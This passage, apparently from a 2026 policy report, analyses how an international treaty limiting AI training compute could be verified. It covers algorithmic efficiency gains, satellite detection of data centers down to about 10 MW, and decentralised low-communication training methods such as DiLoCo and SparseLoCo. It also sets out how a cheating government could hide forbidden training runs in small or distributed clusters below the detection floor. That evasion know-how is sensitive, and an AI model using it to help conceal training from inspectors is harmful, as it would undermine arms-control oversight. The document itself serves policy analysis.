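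A quarter of the innovations took almost no compute to develop, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. A cap of eight H100s per research team would have ruled out only about half of the listed innovations, as would a cap on total operations at the level OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

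This probably understates the role of compute. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that an idea holds up in large models. The operations used per innovation have also grown about 2.5× a year, and if the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. However, researchers with fewer chips would plan their experiments more carefully.

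Barnett's count also treats every innovation as equally important, whereas Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the progress to two. Barnett's figures show that the larger of these, the transformer, took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop, on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 could repeat those experiments in a little over a day, so no plausible cap would have prevented the invention.

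However, a cap could have hidden its value. Gundlach and colleagues argue that innovations of this kind can look modest in small experiments, so researchers might pass over them. Conversely, Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

Economists frame the same question as whether researchers and compute are substitutes. If they are, a lab can make up for missing chips by hiring more people or running more AI systems. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this with two models. In the first, researchers and compute were strong substitutes. But in the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra researchers achieved almost nothing without extra compute.

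A limit on large training runs would therefore probably slow the discoveries that need large experiments but leave many others unaffected. To stop those, governments would have to police clusters as small as eight chips or restrict the research itself.

### Reasoning, reinforcement learning and distillation

Training compute was a reasonable guide to capability when developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training. Several newer techniques have made it a less reliable guide.

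Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which takes more compute per answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the first such models gained as much on some mathematics and science benchmarks as they would have from ten times more pre-training compute.

Developers can also train a model for longer so that it needs less compute to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute cuts run-time compute by a factor of about 10. If the trade works equally well in reverse, a cheater willing to use ten times as much compute on each answer could cut a 10²⁶ FLOP training run to between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. Running the model would then take more chips, so a project with few hidden chips could run fewer copies at once. That limit matters less if a few answers are enough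 to do harm. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone also cut the cost of running a model that achieves a given benchmark score by a factor of about 3 each year.

Developers produce most reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. This adds training compute that many estimates omit. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on the phases after pre-training, with a smaller model. A treaty that counted only pre-training compute would miss much of what made GPT-5 more capable.

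It is unclear how much reinforcement learning helps small projects. A model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward its successes, and Forethought cites evidence that small models stop improving at a much lower level of performance than large ones.

In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the original, so part of the saving comes from how the compute is counted. A cheater doesn't need that extra compute if someone else has already trained the larger model and allows access to it.

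This affects which estimate of a is relevant to a treaty. The post from MIRI measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls, and it deliberately includes distillation. Rates like 16× or 60× could apply to an agreement that bans others from building what leading developers already have. If the agreement bans something that nobody has built, a cheater would have no stronger model to distill and would have to rely on slower kinds of progress. Stopping frontier development early therefore also limits what cheaters can distill, although an agreement can't keep them from using models whose weights are already public.

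### What happens if AI does the research

The estimates so far mostly describe research by people, but AI systems already do part of that work. According to Epoch AI, contributors to OpenAI's Codex project completed very large pieces of code on about 2 percent of their working days in spring 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. If AI takes over most of the research, *a* could rise sharply, because each improvement would make the AI researchers better or more numerous.

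Whether the process would keep accelerating depends on the returns to research. Suppose doubling the total research effort to date multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2ʳ. If r is above 1, each round of progress leads to a bigger one, and if it is below 1, the process fades. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

Ho notes that most of them assume a past rate of 3× a year. His own estimate of 10× would raise r and make a runaway process more likely. But if much of the past progress came from larger training runs, research contributed less to it, and r should be lower. He leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would hold the process back, but he gives roughly a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. In that case, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in January would take 10²¹ by December, which one H100 could perform in about a month.

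Training data and coordination might also limit progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a lack of training data would slow the acceleration without stopping it. Patel and Han's findings partly support this, since AI researchers could test different ways of selecting data. Millions of AI researchers would also have to divide their work and combine the results, which Epoch AI thinks could delay the fastest progress.

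How much all this would help a hidden project depends on how much faster research goes with more compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling compute only doubles the pace. The hidden project in Plan A has about one two-hundredth of the compute that was used for AI research before the deal. Under the square-root assumption, progress that took a year before the deal would take the hidden project about 14 years. If the pace rose only with the fourth root of compute, the same progress would take less than four years. Both estimates assume that the hidden project starts from the same capability as the pre-deal research and copies no published algorithms.

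## Which data centers can be found and which are too small

How long inspectors can rule out a hidden training run depends on the smallest site they can reliably find, called the detection floor. The best public estimate of this floor for satellite images is about 10 megawatts (MW), enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. The largest AI data centers have about 100 times that capacity.

### How analysts recognise a data center

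Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group built its public database of AI data centers, names three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories. The first is heavy cooling equipment, which a data center needs because its chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Much of this equipment usually stands outdoors, and from above the units look like rectangular boxes with fans on top. The second feature is a row of backup generators, usually diesel, beside the building. The third is a substation, which connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually an open grey slab covered in electrical gear, while in China it is often inside its own building.

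None of these signs is conclusive alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that a substation next to a large building may serve other buildings nearby. A big flat-roofed hall with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Analysts need images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less to identify most of the equipment, and about 30 centimetres to count the smaller fans.

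Construction is easier to see than operation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels 10 metres across, show cleared land and new buildings. Sharper images taken before the roof goes on can hint at how many rows of chips the hall will hold. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the sites it tracked took 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt (1,000 MW) of total power, though some of the dates are projections. A rival government would have at least a year's notice of a project on that scale.

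Images can also contradict what a company says. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center firm in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had completed the steel structures at its 100 MW site in Ajman. An image from earlier that month shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

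Permits add details that images lack. American data centers normally need air quality permits for their generators, and the applications often list the planned buildings and the number and size of the generators. Comparing permits with photographs exposed a breach at Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). The company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. However, one side's government issues the permits, so under a treaty they would amount to another declaration that inspectors would still have to check.

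### From images to megawatts

To estimate how much computing a site can do, Epoch AI starts with the cooling. Its researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity follows closely from visible features, such as the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead
- number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server and network overhead)

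IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from lighting and power supplies. The second overhead covers the network and the other parts of the servers. It is about 1.74 for many designs, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts requires 1,740 watts of IT power. Total facility power is about 1.2 times IT power at companies such as Google and Amazon, and about 1.4 times elsewhere.

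One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and the water flow in a permit document implies almost exactly the same figure.

Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The researchers tuned the model partly on the cases they use to test it, so it may do worse on unfamiliar designs. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building that size. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

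An error of a factor of 1.4 matters a great deal at the largest sites. If a site is estimated at 946 MW, the true figure could easily be 270 MW lower. At current efficiency, that is about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or around ten times what a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would need. Satellite images can show that a site exists and roughly how big it is, but somebody has to go inside to count the chips.

The type of chip adds another uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW of IT power and an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. The same power would support about 200,000 with hardware as efficient as that at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer and larger site. Misjudging the chips would therefore cause a bigger error than miscounting the fans. A project relying on Huawei's current chips would also need a larger, more visible site for the same computing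 power.

### Signs that a site is running

A finished building might be empty or only partly in use. Epoch AI judged that one building at Horinger was operating, based partly on a satellite image from August 2026 in which some of its cooling fans had left coloured smears, a sign that they were turning.

Thermal cameras measure heat more directly. In December 2025, SatVu, a British company that sells thermal satellite images, released a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a large bitcoin-mining data center in Texas (SatVu, 2025). The image shows heat from cooling systems and substations, so the method can reveal activity at one of the biggest data centers in the United States. A small site in a city, surrounded by other warm roofs, would be much harder to pick out. SatVu launched another satellite with the same resolution in March 2026.

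Exhaust can also reveal activity. Colossus 2 gets power from a gas plant about 1.5 kilometres away in Mississippi. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon et al., 2026) looked for the plant's pollution with TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans the mainland United States every hour. Each TEMPO pixel covers 2 by 4.5 kilometres, so a single image would not have been enough. The researchers rotated the images so that the wind always blew the same way, averaged them over two-week periods, and subtracted the pollution present before the turbines arrived. They also corrected their results using emissions measured at seven other power plants.

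TEMPO first detected a plume in December 2025, at about 530 kilograms an hour. From March to August 2026 emissions averaged 870 kilograms an hour, about 19 times the 47 or so expected under the plant's permit. Most of the turbines lacked the pollution controls that the permit requires. If emissions had been at the permitted level, TEMPO would have missed the plume. A 10 MW plant with turbines as dirty as those at Colossus 2 would emit only about 9 kilograms an hour. The method can therefore help show when a very large gas-powered site starts running, but it cannot find small ones.

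### How much of the world's compute analysts have located

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. A year earlier it covered about 15 percent, all at 13 sites in the United States. In late November 2026 the database listed 96 sites totaling 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, an average of about 157 megawatts per site.

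The missing half is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and, in the United States, rarely includes sites that will stay below about 100 MW. It also has no inspectors or spies. But it concedes that smaller data centers are harder to find and could together hold a lot of compute.

The database is also a weak test of whether analysts could find a secret site, because Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases before looking for it in satellite images. For example, it learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. Researchers then searched images of the county, noticed freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption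 of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), a study from another field, also started from existing records. It used vendors' records and then checked each address against aerial images, some of which were out of date.

Epoch AI has sometimes found data centers without a tip. Its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for part of a Meta data center nearby, though they were searching a business park where data centers were likely. The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, even very large ones, because the buildings can look too generic.

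Searching a whole country would also be expensive for a private group. Commercial images cost at least about $15 per square kilometre, so covering China once would cost more than $140 million. Governments with their own satellites could do it for less, but they would still have to examine the images and repeat the search as new buildings went up.

Sales records put a rough limit on how many AI chips could be missing. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, estimates that limit using Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. About 1.1 million more were in Chinese hands, and the other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million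 chips unaccounted for. No hidden cluster could be larger than that, but the limit is loose, and knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is.

### The largest sites are becoming easier to see

A project that tried to match the leading developers would be very hard to hide. In September 2026 the largest operating AI data center was Colossus 2, with about 946 MW of IT power. By November a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Among sites now under construction, Epoch AI expects Fairwater in Wisconsin to be the largest, reaching about 2,263 MW in 2028.

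Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. It also reports that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to about 1.1 million at Colossus 2 in mid-2026. Capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. The largest sites therefore become easier to spot each year, but more slowly than their computing capacity grows.

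### Why smaller sites are harder to distinguish

Koopmanschap and Barten compared what an observer could notice at three sizes of site. They assumed that each H100-equivalent needs about a kilowatt.

| Size of site | Power draw | Cooling visible from outside | Other users with similar equipment or power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines |
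| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

A 10 MW data center stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of its building. The chips and their supporting equipment fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so an array of tall cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is suspicious.

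At 1 MW that clue disappears, because cooling towers of this kind make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. Smaller data centers tend to use air-cooled chillers, which are common on the roofs of hospitals and offices. At 0.1 MW the whole facility can fit into a 12-metre container, and its cooling units are of a type found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. A sharper camera would not help much, because the equipment is the same as on ordinary buildings. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures from more angles, but still only of the outside, and the other state can close its airspace.

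Electricity records have the same weakness. A data center draws power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops. A utility would notice a 10 MW load, but the steady draw alone wouldn't show what it was for, because cryptocurrency mines and many factories also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW. The Verifier would also need the utilities' cooperation to see the records. A 2023 estimate put the worldwide number of data centers above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325, probably an undercount, and the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000.

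False alarms therefore increase as inspectors look for smaller data centers. A test that flags 1 percent of innocent sites would produce about 10 false alarms among 1,000 large data centers, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. It would produce 200 among 20,000 small data centers and 10,000 among a million ordinary commercial buildings.

Combining electricity data with images can still be useful, because a building that looks ordinary may use a surprising amount of power. Sound and vibration sensors might confirm a suspicion, but they have to be close to the building, so inspectors can't use them to search a whole country. Informants and sales records don't depend on how a building looks, but they too become less useful at small sites, which employ fewer people and leave less paperwork.

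If operators tried to hide their data centers, the smallest detectable site would be larger. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could confidently rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest of these would be difficult to hide.

### The evidence for a floor of 10 MW

The 10 MW figure comes mainly from one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that labels buildings in satellite images as data centers or not. It correctly labelled every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

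Four misses are too few to establish a detection rate. A classifier that found half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample also has no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the smallest data center this classifier can detect could be anywhere in that range, or about 3,200 to 10,000 H100s.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this single analysis. They take it as evidence that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not as a lower limit, since intelligence agencies may have better methods. The information on cooling equipment gives the figure some independent support, because it explains why data centers should become hard to recognize somewhere between 10 MW and 1 MW.

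However, Clymer's result may also overstate how easy detection is, because recognising a data center in an image is simpler than finding one among all the buildings in a country. Epoch AI, which searches for sites, says it has trouble finding those below about 100 MW, and the Federation of American Scientists limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. A government with good intelligence might do much better than either. On public evidence, 10 MW is a reasonable estimate of the smallest data center an analyst can recognise when looking at the right building. The smallest one an analyst could find without knowing where to look is probably larger.

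Several proposed limits are already below this floor. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above a stated size. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take about 290,000 H100s running for 100 days. One sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP (about 2,900 H100s over the same period) and one at 10²⁴ (about 290). The strictest proposal would also monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Satellites could help enforce the 10²⁷ limit, but the others would depend on declarations, chip tracking and informants from the start.

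### Why finding hidden capacity fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first, because monitoring known chips and tracking new ones remain possible at much lower thresholds.

At a known site, inspectors can monitor each chip individually. A lower threshold means more sites to monitor and higher costs, but each chip is no harder to monitor. If the monitoring proves unreliable, inspectors can cut power to the building and check that it stays off. New chips come from so few factories that governments could halt production as a last resort. Secret factories might become practical if violations needed only simple chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the factories would still be larger and easier to find than the data centers they supplied.

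Inspectors can't shut down a hidden data center as a last resort, because they don't know about it. Smaller data centers are also harder to find, because their outward signs are weaker and more innocent buildings resemble them.

This ranking depends on some generous assumptions about the other two tasks. The analysis assumes that the monitoring systems work and doesn't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. It also excludes consumer graphics cards, which might become capable of a violation as thresholds fall. Monitoring at known sites might therefore fail before the search for hidden ones, for instance if a government defeats the devices in its own buildings. The argument is stronger as a claim about how each task changes with size than as a ranking. It also doesn't imply that researchers should concentrate on detection, and Koopmanschap and Barten suggest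 that progress may be easier on the other two tasks.

### How a forbidden run shrinks below the floor

Suppose an agreement bans a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a cheater is willing to train for 100 days. At the H100 speed assumed earlier and 40 percent utilization, the run needs about 29,000 chips. Together they draw roughly 29 MW, which is well above the detection floor.

The table shows how soon fewer chips would be enough, using two of the yearly rates from the previous section.

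| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10,000 H100s are enough | Years until 1,000 are enough | Years until 100 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 2.6 | 8 | 14 |
| 3× | 1 | 3 | 5 |

At the slower rate, satellites can help detect this run for another two or three years, and its power demand takes most of a decade to fall to that of a hospital. At the faster rate, satellites stop being useful and the run's power demand falls to a hospital's level within about three years. At Ho's guess of 10× a year, 10,000 H100s would be enough for the run after about six months.

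Better chips shorten these times further. Satellites detect cooling equipment, which depends on a site's power and not on how much computing that power supports. Performance per watt has risen about 1.34× a year. At that rate, if the detection floor stays at 10 MW, the computing that fits below it would grow from 10,000 H100-equivalents now to about 43,000 in five years. Even without any progress in algorithms, less than four years from now a 10 MW site could carry out the original run of 10²⁶ FLOP. With better chips and better algorithms together, the forbidden run fits into 10 MW after about 18 months at the slower rate of algorithmic progress and 9 months at the faster one.

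The example leaves out several things that would help the cheater. It uses the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles about twice as fast. If the 40 percent rate held, the run would need only about 15,000 H100s. A cheater who could wait 200 days would need half that many. The example also assumes all the chips are in one place, but a run split between several sites could use smaller ones.

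The example also omits factors that would help inspectors. Algorithmic gains may be smaller at small scale, which would slow the reductions in the table's later rows. Developers also need compute for experiments and failed attempts, so a real project would probably use more chips than its final run needs. If inspectors tracked all new chip production, a cheater might have to keep using older chips, which need more power. The example also assumes that detection doesn't improve. A method that could reliably find 1 MW sites would give inspectors about another year and a half at the faster rate, with both trends included, or a little over three years at the slower one.

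For a frontier-scale run, the trend goes the other way. By mid-2028, Fairwater should have about 2,263 MW, while the forbidden run in this example would need about 4 to 10 MW. Satellites could then watch the sites where developers train the most advanced models, but a run just large enough to break the ban could take place in a data center with less than a two-hundredth of Fairwater's power.

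## Training spread over many sites

Satellite analysts can recognise a data center of about 10 MW, but a government could divide a forbidden training run among many sites that each look like an ordinary business. This was impractical until recently because chips working on the same model had to exchange enormous amounts of data after every step. Low-communication training cuts that exchange by a factor of hundreds or thousands, and several groups have used it to train language models over ordinary internet connections.

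### Why ordinary training keeps chips together

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take one H100 about 800 years, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips. In data parallelism, groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different examples. After every step, the groups exchange gradients, the corrections each group has calculated for the model's parameters. They all apply the average correction, so the copies stay identical. Developers also split the model itself across chips, which pass intermediate results to each other within each step.

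Both arrangements need very fast links. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same cluster exchange tens of gigabytes a second. Internet connections carry hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousandth of the speed between servers. Exchanging the gradients of a model with billions of parameters would take tens of minutes over a home connection, while a data center finishes a whole training step in less than a second.

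For larger models, the delay makes training impractical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters). At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each training step would take about eight days and the whole run 5,000 years.

The chips also have to keep pace with each other, so one failure can stop them all. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. In a single building, technicians can replace a faulty chip and restart training from a saved copy of the model.

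### How low-communication training works

The newer methods let each site work alone most of the time:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a set number of steps, H, without contacting the others.
3. It calculates how far its parameters have moved, compresses this update and sends it.
4. The sites average the updates, apply the result to the shared model and start the next round from there.

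Let θ stand for the shared parameters at the start of a round, and θᵣ for the parameters at site r after H steps. With R sites, and leaving out compression, the new shared model is:

θ_new = θ − α × (1/R) × Σ(θ − θᵣ)

The number α sets how much of the average update to apply. If α is 1, the new model is the average of all the copies. The sites communicate once every H steps, so if H is 100, they exchange data a hundredth as often as in ordinary training.

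In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) traces the idea of training across many sites to local SGD, a 2019 variant of stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a model's parameters. In 2023, Google researchers introduced DiLoCo, which applied the idea to language models. They found that sites could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in performance. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends one part of the model at a time while training continues, so the chips spend less time waiting. Decoupled DiLoCo, from 2026, does not require the sites to finish together, so a run can continue when some sites fail and can mix different kinds of chip.

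SparseLoCo, another method from 2025, compresses the updates much further. It sends only the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096 values. Each change takes 14 bits, including 12 for its position, compared with 32 bits for an uncompressed value. This makes the update about 146 times smaller. The site records what it left out and adds it to later updates, so small changes still count eventually. If the sites also communicate only every 30 steps, they send about 4,400 times less data than if they exchanged full gradients at every step.

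When sites train separate copies of a model, the copies drift apart, and averaging them produces a worse model than training in one place. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If that trend continued, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a centralised one. This is only a rough estimate, because the experiments used far fewer sites.

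These methods require every site to hold the entire model, which excludes most home computers. Avraham and colleagues at the startup Pluralis Research instead split the model among participants and compressed the data passing between the parts by a factor of about 100. Splitting a model this way becomes easier as models grow. If a model's layers become twice as wide, the data passing between them doubles but the computing within them quadruples, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time.

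### Reinforcement learning needs less communication

Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at a task, which machines can do independently. They send back only their attempts to a central cluster, which uses the scored attempts to adjust the model. The machines occasionally need a newer version of the model, but they can use one a few steps out of date, so slow transfers need not delay the run.

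In INTELLECT-2, a project by the startup Prime Intellect, more than 800 machines generated the attempts used to train a 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, these machines used four times as much compute as the chips that updated the model. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a similar arrangement, in which home computers generate the attempts an ocean away from the cluster that does the training.

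The quality of the resulting models is less certain. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though distributed training may not be the cause. Reinforcement learning also needs a capable model to start from. A government that already had one could do perhaps four-fifths of the remaining work outside its main cluster.

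### The largest public runs

The best-documented large run trained Covenant-72B, a model with about 72 billion parameters. It took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which about 150 H100s in one data center could perform in 90 days. Templar's *Checkpoint One* gives the launch date as 12 September 2025, and the developers announced the finished model in March 2026.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average of 17 participants contributed to each round and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, an earlier and much smaller model, was about 82 percent.

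Anyone could join, but few people own the necessary hardware. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (BlockEden.xyz, 2026) describes the participants as anonymous contributors on home internet connections. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which rent for about $50 an hour according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023. Covenant-72B did worse on some tests of everyday reasoning. The comparison isn't controlled, since Llama 2 had nearly twice as much training data and the two datasets differed in quality. *ImportAI 449* (2026) likens Covenant-72B to a standard language model from 2023 or 2024. Training over the internet evidently didn't ruin the model, but it was well behind the frontier.

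Other runs have used more parameters or more participants, but most have used much less compute. The table's figures for Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B use a standard approximation that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data.

| Run | Parameters | Training data | Compute | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Chips computing 82% of the time |
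| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 63% as efficient as centralised H100s |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | About 65% of data center speed |

Pluralis-8B comes closest to the popular idea of volunteers pooling home computers. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most with consumer graphics cards, and they joined or left more than 1,200 times in total. Orion-100B is larger than Covenant-72B only in parameters. Its developers rented 48 chips in five American data centers to show that their system worked, and stopped after about two days to save money.

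Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind in both parameters and compute. The claim about compute is uncertain, because Epoch AI estimates that three earlier runs each used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. One of them, probably Nous Research's Consilience, may have used slightly more than Covenant-72B.

Announcements of still larger models have so far produced few results. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration in which four machines trained a 176-billion-parameter model over the internet, but a demonstration can be very short. BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers, wrote in April 2026 that the network behind Covenant-72B planned a trillion-parameter run for May. The network's next release was Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which has 10 billion parameters. It came from a contest in which participants separately tried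 to improve the current best version.

### How far internet-based training could scale

When Epoch AI made its forecast in December 2025, the largest internet-based training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years.

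Epoch AI doubts that this will happen before 2030. It expects that developers can overcome slow connections by combining existing methods, though nobody has tested all of these together at large scale. They would have more trouble gathering enough chips. To estimate how many a network could attract, Epoch AI used two precedents:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. In 100 days that would amount to a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
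- The Bitcoin network uses equipment and buildings worth about $30 billion. The same money would pay for an AI data center of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Using these precedents, Epoch AI estimates that internet-based runs could grow to 50 to 5,000 times their 2025 size. The low end assumes something like a very successful charity, and the high end assumes a network that pays contributors as reliably as Bitcoin does. Kryś and colleagues caution that Folding@home's raw speed doesn't translate directly to AI training, which is a different kind of computation. Payment may also be less dependable than the Bitcoin comparison implies. BlockEden.xyz reports that when the team behind Covenant-72B left its network in April 2026, the digital token used to pay participants lost at least a fifth of its value.

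Growth in 2026 has fallen short of the earlier trend. A 20-fold increase would have taken the record past 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year, and none of the public runs described above comes close.

But these networks could undermine a fixed limit without catching up with the frontier. Suppose an agreement bans a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a run the size of Covenant-72B could reach that capability in about five years, even if internet-based training runs never get larger. If efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year, it would take about 13 years.

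### Volunteers, large companies and hidden clusters

Volunteer networks are easy to detect because they have to recruit in public. Covenant-72B recorded its participants on a blockchain, and Pluralis-8B had a public dashboard. Volunteer networks could be harder to stop. Kryś and colleagues warn that if a network had no central operator, governments would have nobody to hold responsible and no obvious way to shut it down.

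No training network had reached that point when they wrote in 2025, and the 2026 runs still had central parts. Covenant-72B relied on a commercial storage service, and Pluralis used its own system to control who could join its run. But BlockEden.xyz reports that after the Covenant-72B team left, participants restarted the team's projects from the public code. A government might therefore be unable to shut down such a network by arresting its founders.

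Large companies spread training over several sites mainly because no single location can supply enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 among the models trained this way. Nvidia has trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, would be feasible. Each site would use about 430 megawatts on average, more than 40 times as much as the smallest site satellite analysts can recognise. Inspectors could easily find these sites, but they would have to add up the computing capacity at all of them to know how large a run could be.

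A government that used many small, unregistered clusters would be much harder to catch. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, modelled this case and found that such training could exceed existing compute thresholds, at costs that rise steeply with scale. The analysis extrapolates from published experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, so it is least reliable for the largest runs. It also assumes that the government has all the good training data it needs.

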